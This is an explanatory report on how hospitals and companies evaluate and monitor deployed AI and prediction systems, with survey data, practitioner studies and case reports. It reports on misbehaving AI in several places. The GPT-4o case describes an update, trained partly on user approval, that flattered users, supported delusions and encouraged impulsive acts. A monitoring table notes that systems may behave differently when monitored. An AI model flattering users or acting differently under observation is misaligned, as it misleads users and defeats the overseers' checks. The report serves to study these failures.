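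A trial's results depend partly on its site because staff and existing standards differ. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which may have left less for the assistant to improve. A rural clinic without such checks might gain more, or its staff might have no time to respond to the warnings. US veterans' hospitals have different doctors and patients from the Polish centres, which may be one reason the colonoscopy results differ.

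Trials are also too small to rule out rare harm. In the Kenyan trial, independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to the assistant among 4,693 patients. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.064%, or one patient in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the assistant could still seriously harm as many as 250 patients annually. Only monitoring after the trial could show whether the real number is close to zero.

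Before relying on a published trial, a deployer should check whether its own staff will use the same version of the system for the same task, with similar workload and training. If not, it can still use the trial to choose its measures and estimate how many cases it needs. A hospital can then measure the effect on its own patients by introducing the system on randomly chosen wards first, or by withholding some alerts at random. After a major update, repeating the exercise with cases whose correct answers are known would show within weeks whether nurses have begun to accept more wrong advice.

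## Surveys and reviews of what deployers do

A large hospital could afford most of the methods described so far but may not use them. The most detailed figures on what hospitals actually do come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital information technology. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed the 2024 answers about predictive AI. This category includes machine learning and older statistical models that give patients a risk score, so it would cover the invented hospital's alert software.

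### What US hospitals say they check

The survey ran from April to September 2024, and 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded. Among those that said whether they used predictive AI, 71% did, up from 66% a year earlier. The survey asked the hospitals using it what share of their models they had evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system.

| Share of models evaluated | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring after introduction |
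|---|---|---|---|
| All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or few | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Any (rounded separately) | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |

That leaves only about 3–5% of users, so very few hospitals said outright that they did none of this. The "don't know" answers are more worrying. The survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, any monitoring results probably don't reach senior management regularly.

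In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter of hospitals named four. Several groups can contribute more expertise than one, but each may assume that another is dealing with an alarm. The invented hospital avoids this by giving every measure in its monitoring record one owner.

Nearly half of hospitals did not respond to the survey. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that non-respondents were more likely to be small, rural and independent. They and ONC both gave more weight to responses from under-represented kinds of hospital. Weighting cannot correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because nobody there could answer questions about AI. If only half of the AI users among the non-respondents monitored any model, the national figure would be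 about 65% instead of 79%.

### Different figures from the same survey

A 2025 *Health Affairs* paper by Paige Nong and colleagues found that in 2023, 61% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. ONC's figures for the same year are much higher, at 80% and 73%.

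Both analyses use the 2023 survey, which had a 58% response rate. The paper's "local evaluation" measure and the survey question behind ONC's figures both cover evaluation on a hospital's own data. ONC's figures are probably higher because they include hospitals that evaluated only some or a few of their models. The shares that evaluated all or most of their models in 2023 were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, almost exactly the paper's results.

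Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) quotes the paper's conclusion that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated models for bias", which fits this reading. It also states that 56% did not report evaluating for bias at all. If the explanation is right, that statement is misleading, because about half of those hospitals had evaluated some or a few models.

The published figures for monitoring in 2024 also differ, for similar reasons. ONC reports that 79% of hospitals with models monitored at least one of them and 58% monitored most or all. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that 53% monitored most or all, probably because they also included hospitals whose models are not built into their electronic records. They also found that 47% of users evaluated most or all of their models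 for accuracy and bias and monitored them, while 33% did none of these three things for most or all of their models.

### Which hospitals check least

ONC also breaks down the results by hospital type. The last three columns below appear to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, because the figures are consistent with those totals.

| | Use predictive AI, 2024 | Evaluate accuracy, 2023 | Evaluate accuracy, 2024 | Monitor after introduction, 2024 |
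|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| Other hospitals | 80% | 63% | 74% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

The gap in accuracy checks between independent hospitals and those in a system grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals may skip evaluation because of its cost, because they lack the technical skill or financial incentive, or because they believe nobody requires it. Some may also underestimate the possible harm.

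Small hospitals also have too few alerts to detect a decline in performance quickly. A hospital a twentieth the size of the hypothetical one would get 100 alerts a month, so it would need 20 months to collect the 2,000 alerts that let the larger hospital reliably detect a fall in positive predictive value from 20% to 15%. Pooling results with similar hospitals could shorten that wait, but more money would not. Nong suggested modelling technical help on the regional centres that the government set up when hospitals were adopting electronic records.

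The high figures for for-profit hospitals need caution. The share that checked for accuracy equaled the share that checked for bias in both years (85% in the first and 83% in the second), while every other group in the table checked for bias less often than accuracy. A few large chains may have given one answer for all their hospitals. If so, the 222 for-profit hospitals in the 2024 sample represent far fewer independent answers.

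Hospitals were also less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than those for clinical care, but administrative models can harm patients too. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined a scheduling tool that used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss appointments, and double-booked their slots. If both patients booked into a slot came, each got less time. Instead of double-booking, the health system offered patients likely to miss appointments flexible times, video appointments and help with transport.

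### Generative AI has spread faster than the data on monitoring

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. In that survey, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting clinical notes from recordings of visits, at 73% of hospitals, slightly ahead of predicting inpatients' risks, at 70%.

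The paper measures adoption but not evaluation or monitoring. The 2024 monitoring figures therefore don't cover what has become the most common use of AI in US hospitals, for which labels are also harder to get. Some hospitals started using generative AI with little practice in checking models. In 2024, 28% of the hospitals that did not check most of their predictive models in any of the three ways already had generative AI.

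### The barriers that practitioners describe

Rao and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST, asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult, which the hospital survey doesn't explain. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal staff, another had 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 attendees. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

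| Category | What it checks | Main problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missing labels, unclear baselines and thresholds, drift that is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether the service stays reliable | Logs scattered across many machines, costs beyond computing |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how they change each other's behaviour, little knowledge of who the users are |
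| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | Systems that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and policies | Complex and changing rules, little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No agreed measures of benefit, harm spread too thinly to appear in incident reports |

The invented hospital's monitoring record mostly concerns functionality. Its count of events among patients without an alert also relates to human factors, because it could show that nurses have become less careful with those patients.

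Attendees also mentioned barriers that affected every category, including the cost of monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff, a lack of accepted standards and poor visibility into vendors' products. Employees may use AI through personal accounts, which their employer's logs do not cover. One attendee expected people to ignore automatic requests for feedback or to answer only when unhappy. Another found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

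Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers are neglecting a problem practitioners care about. The comparison cannot show how many organisations have the problem, because it is based on counts of comments and papers, not deployers. The two smaller workshops were also by invitation, so there is no response rate.

The federal workshop included staff from the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Rao and colleagues quote everyone anonymously and combine the comments from all three workshops, so their findings cannot show whether government agencies face different problems from companies. They cite earlier warnings that many agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms.

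### Interviews, vendors' claims and live evidence

Naveed and colleagues drew on a wider range of sources for their November 2026 review of monitoring in production. They screened 6,860 search results, followed citations, and kept 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from "grey" literature such as preprints and vendors' websites. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 have no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

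Of the 45 unevaluated sources, 42 are grey literature, mostly vendors' pages. Eight of the nine live evaluations come from academic papers. Vendors often cite numbers of customers instead of results. One claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but this doesn't show that the product catches faults. Most of the formal evaluations measure technical performance, such as detection accuracy or speed, and few examine whether staff fixed problems sooner or the organisation got better results.

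The review also pools eight interview studies with 126 participants in total and seven surveys with 720. Most participants were engineers, operations staff or managers in fields including health care, finance and government. One interview study, which also reviewed the literature, divided the work into five steps: define, measure, assess, act and control. Practitioners reported difficulty even with the first steps, such as choosing measures and configuring tools.

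Across all 94 sources, the most common complaints were that faults are hard to trace to their cause (31 sources) and that responsibilities are unclear or skills are lacking (30). Missing labels and badly set thresholds each came up in 15 sources. This ranking only partly reflects deployers' experience. About two thirds of the individual mentions come from publications that present a method or tool, and their authors have reason to stress the problems it solves.

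Still, the complaints fit the review's finding that software usually detects problems and sends alarms, while people do most of the work of choosing what to measure and finding out what went wrong. A hospital that buys a monitoring tool should therefore also budget for staff time.

There is less evidence from banking than its long history of model validation would suggest. Naveed and colleagues cite three sources that evaluated monitoring in finance, and one each in health care and government. Two focus-group studies covered 67 people in finance and retail. One attendee at the NIST workshops thought finance was ahead of other sectors in identifying signs of harm. Banks may do a great deal of monitoring that they never publish, which a literature review would miss.

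### How much a "yes" tells us

The hospital survey has a single item for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked its software once, a month after switching it on, can truthfully give the same answer as one that compares alerts with outcomes every month. A hospital that only tracks changes in the software's inputs can also give that answer, although drift experiments found that alarms based on such changes may have little to do with harm.

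The survey also has no question about what the monitoring found. If the invented hospital's positive predictive value fell from 20% to 12%, and the head of nursing received a report but nobody investigated, the hospital could still answer that it monitors all its models.

The survey may overstate how much hospitals evaluate their models, because many respondents were probably reporting on their own work. The chief information officer typically completed the survey, and in 55% of hospitals a senior executive such as the chief information officer was among those accountable for evaluating models. The survey could also understate evaluation, because clinical departments may run checks that technology staff don't know about.

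The change over time is somewhat more believable than the levels, because the survey asked about accuracy and bias in both years. The share of users who evaluated all or most models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Some of that rise could come from respondents learning which answer people expect.

More specific questions would make the answers easier to check. A survey could ask when a hospital last compared a model's outputs with real outcomes, what the result was, what threshold the hospital had set, and what staff did the last time a result crossed it. The invented hospital could answer all four from its monitoring record and investigation notes.

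## Case reports of deployed systems that missed their objectives

Case reports fill part of the gap left by the hospital survey, because they describe what an organisation wanted, what it changed, which checks it had and how the fault was found. They are poor evidence of how well a check works in general, since a fault usually becomes a published case only after the checks have missed it. Suppose a provider makes 100 faulty changes in a year, its tests catch 95 before release, users complain about four, and nobody notices the last one. The public would hear of at most four faults, all of which the tests had missed.

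### Three changes to Claude Code

From early March 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code complained that its work was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each meant to make the tool faster, cheaper to run or less wordy.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
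| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic's tests did detect the effect of the first change. Reasoning effort governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and on high effort some users had waited so long that the tool seemed frozen. At medium effort, the tests showed slightly lower quality and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good trade, but users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so the company eventually restored the old one. More testing would not have settled how much quality users were willing to give up for speed, but a trial of the new default on a small share of users might have.

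The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has access to its reasons for each edit. When a user came back after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted old reasoning at every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

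This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after an hour's break, which a test that runs a task from start to finish doesn't include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug and didn't measure how often Opus 4.7 would raise a false alarm about sound code.

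The third change was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Reliably detecting a drop that small can take hundreds or thousands of cases. Anthropic could have run the broader tests before release, and it now plans to do so for every change to the tool's instructions.

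The first two changes were in use together from 26 March to 7 April. They affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline with no single cause. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. It credits users who sent reports through the tool or posted reproducible examples.

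Outside measurements were not always reliable either. One user analyzed stored sessions and concluded that the depth of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. A member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny replied that a display setting kept the reasoning out of stored sessions, so the user may have mistaken missing records for shallower reasoning. But bcherny acknowledged in the same reply that two February changes would have affected the depth of reasoning. A deployer that monitors a model through its logs has to check that the logs still record the same things.

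Anthropic also plans to have more of its staff use the public version, and to gradually release any change that might lower quality.

### Server faults behind Claude in 2025

Anthropic had published a similar account in September 2025, though that time it had not meant to change its models' behaviour. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault on 5 August began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers share work made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

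Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes discarded the most likely next piece of text. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this last fault until engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

The average figures understate what some users experienced. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so a few people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Yet even if every misdirected request in early August had failed, the overall success rate for Sonnet 4 would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. The invented hospital could similarly miss a fault confined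 to one ward, so it should count failures by ward as well as in total.

Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's seemingly routine server change. A dated list of every change, including routine ones, would have made the connection easier to spot.

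Anthropic deployed its first fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It also promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service, where they could catch faults in how requests reach the servers. The 2026 problems came instead from the tool's code, settings and instructions, and did not affect Anthropic's API, the direct connection that other companies' software uses. A hospital whose software called Claude through the API could therefore have received worse answers in August 2025, but the 2026 problems would not have affected its answers in March 2026.

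### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It praised almost any idea, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints that it supported delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

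Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models already had a whole section against sycophancy. But none of the tests OpenAI ran before releasing a model measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released a model update. Its standard tests generally looked good. The small group of users who got the update in an A/B test, which compares their responses with those of other users, also seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

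The favourable ratings were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI uses to train its models, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. A model trained partly to win approval can be expected to do well on a test of approval. The evaluation of the US health algorithm had the same weakness when users judged the algorithm by how well it predicted cost.

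Testers' doubts shouldn't always block a release, because people who try out every update will sometimes feel uneasy about a good one. OpenAI's account gives no figures on how often that happens. It's better to turn a vague doubt into a test. Testers could have written 100 messages describing bad plans and counted how often the old and new versions approved of them, which might have taken a day or two.

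By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that a hacker claimed to have obtained the hidden instructions from before and after the reversal, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. Because OpenAI had changed those instructions as an emergency fix, the differences may show the fix rather than the cause. OpenAI mainly blames a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial separately.

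OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release despite good A/B results, and announce even subtle updates. It has since announced some small changes in its release notes, including a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In late 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that the system cost $47 million and that a state document described it as designed to run without human intervention. Michigan charged people accused of fraud penalties of four times the disputed amount and collected some of the money from wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology.

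Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the accused person had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
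| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

An earlier review of only some of the cases had found 93% of the findings wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

In most of the reversed fraud findings, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported partway through the review that only 5% of reversals were cases with no overpayment at all. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments but very bad at identifying fraud, which requires intent. A check that scored it on overpayments could have missed the false fraud findings.

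Human review did not prevent mistakes either, since the agency reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator. The gap between 44% and 85% is not a reliable measure of how much human review helped, because the investigators may have received different kinds of cases.

Appeals provided early evidence of whether the fraud findings held up. A state audit in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). For comparison, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions across all kinds of appeal in the year to September 2016. But appeals settled only about 7% of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period. The state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so many could not appeal in time.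 An agency that counted appeals without checking their results could have taken the small number as a sign of accuracy.

The agency ran the system without human checks for 22 months, until August 2015. Government Technology reports, citing agency records, that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before then. Officials would neither confirm nor deny the suspected cause, the transfer of data from a 30-year-old mainframe. Outsiders did much to expose the false findings. Local journalists reported on people who had been wrongly accused, claimants filed a class action in 2015, and a member of Congress, Sander Levin, called for a review of every case. The agency finished its review in August 2017, nearly four years after the system started, and was refunding more than $20.8 million.

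Staff could have found the problem by checking 40 randomly chosen findings before sending any letters. If the later reversal rate of 85% already applied, about 34 of the 40 would have been wrong. At an hour per case, the check would have taken one person one week.

Bridge Michigan reported that staff now have to review every accusation of fraud, though a lawyer told the news site that people still called him every day with similar problems. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it would replace its "antiquated" system.

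### House prices that Zillow could not predict

The US property website Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes through a service called Zillow Offers. To make money, it had to forecast what each home would sell for. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). On 2 November it announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff.

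The housing market had changed during the pandemic. Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing data company Zonda, commented in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models". Zillow Offers had also grown, with quarterly revenue more than six times that of a year earlier, when the pandemic had depressed sales.

Zillow would learn how accurate each price forecast was only after renovating and selling the home. Meanwhile, it bought about three homes for each one it sold. A shortage of renovation and resale capacity pushed some sales into the next quarter, which delayed the prices that would have shown how far off the forecasts were. Zillow paused new purchases in mid-October, citing limited capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that it soon became clear the company had overpaid. After deciding to stop, Zillow still expected to lose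 another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought, some of which were presumably already under contract.

A company that buys homes can also overpay on average even when its offers are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. A test of its forecasts can miss this. Suppose the offers are 5% too high for half of all homes and 5% too low for the other half. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three quarters of the homes the company buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average. To detect this, the company has to compare forecasts with resale prices for the homes it bought.

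Independent valuations of a sample of homes might have shown that offers were too high at the time, but valuers in July could not have known November's prices either. A limit on the number of unsold homes would have been safer. If Zillow had bought homes only as fast as it sold them, it would have bought about 3,000 in the quarter instead of 9,680, and at the same average loss per home the write-down would have been about $95 million.

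### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

An AI system can also harm its deployer while working as designed, if the wrong person controls it. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report, which describes five months of preparation. The attackers took over an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two more developers. They carried out the theft nine days later.

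It is uncertain how much the AI tool mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says that the tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI model for the other steps. They might have reached the same systems without the tool.

Binance had noticed an earlier part of the attack in June, when it found malicious software on another engineer's computer. It replaced the machine and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*). By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

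Accuracy tests and user ratings would not reveal this kind of misuse, because the tool's answers may be good. A deployer can limit access, require approval for sensitive actions, and set an alarm for unusual use, such as an engineer's account suddenly using the tool to reach colleagues' machines. At Binance, there were nine days in which such an alarm could have helped. Segal also recommends promising staff in advance that they will not be punished for reporting a mistake made while job hunting, since otherwise they have a reason to keep quiet.

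### Which signal came first

| Case | First known signal | Earlier check that might have caught the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, lower effort | Anthropic's tests, before release | Trial of the new default on some users |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Users' complaints | Test that resumes a session after a long break |
| Claude Code, short replies | Broader tests, after release | The same tests before release |
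| Claude servers, misdirected requests | Users' complaints | Continuous tests on the live service |
| GPT-4o | Testers' doubts, before release | Test for flattery |
| MiDAS | Data problem, over a year before the agency acted | Staff review of random findings |
| Zillow | Resale prices below forecasts | Limit on unsold homes |
| Binance | Infected computer in June | Narrower access and an alarm for unusual use |

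In half of these cases, someone in the organisation had a warning, or should have had one, well before the damage was complete. Anthropic measured a small loss of quality and accepted it, OpenAI set its testers' doubts aside, Michigan's officials reportedly should have known about bad data, and Binance treated its first infection as dealt with. More monitoring might not have helped unless someone had also decided in advance what they must do about a weak warning.

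The checks in the last column are easy to name now that the faults are known, but before release Anthropic would have had to think of testing an hour's break among thousands of other possibilities. Some of the checks can help even against faults that nobody has imagined. These include reviewing a random sample of decisions, releasing a change to a few users first and limiting how many decisions are made before their outcomes are known.

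The accounts also differ in how far they can be trusted. Anthropic writes that it never deliberately lowers the quality of its models, but readers cannot check this from its reports. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is more believable because it is embarrassing, but the company's first statement said much less. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) called the first statement "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one that followed. In Michigan, a state auditor and the courts examined the agency's conduct independently. Zillow had to report its losses to investors, but about two weeks earlier it had blamed the pause in buying on a lack of capacity.
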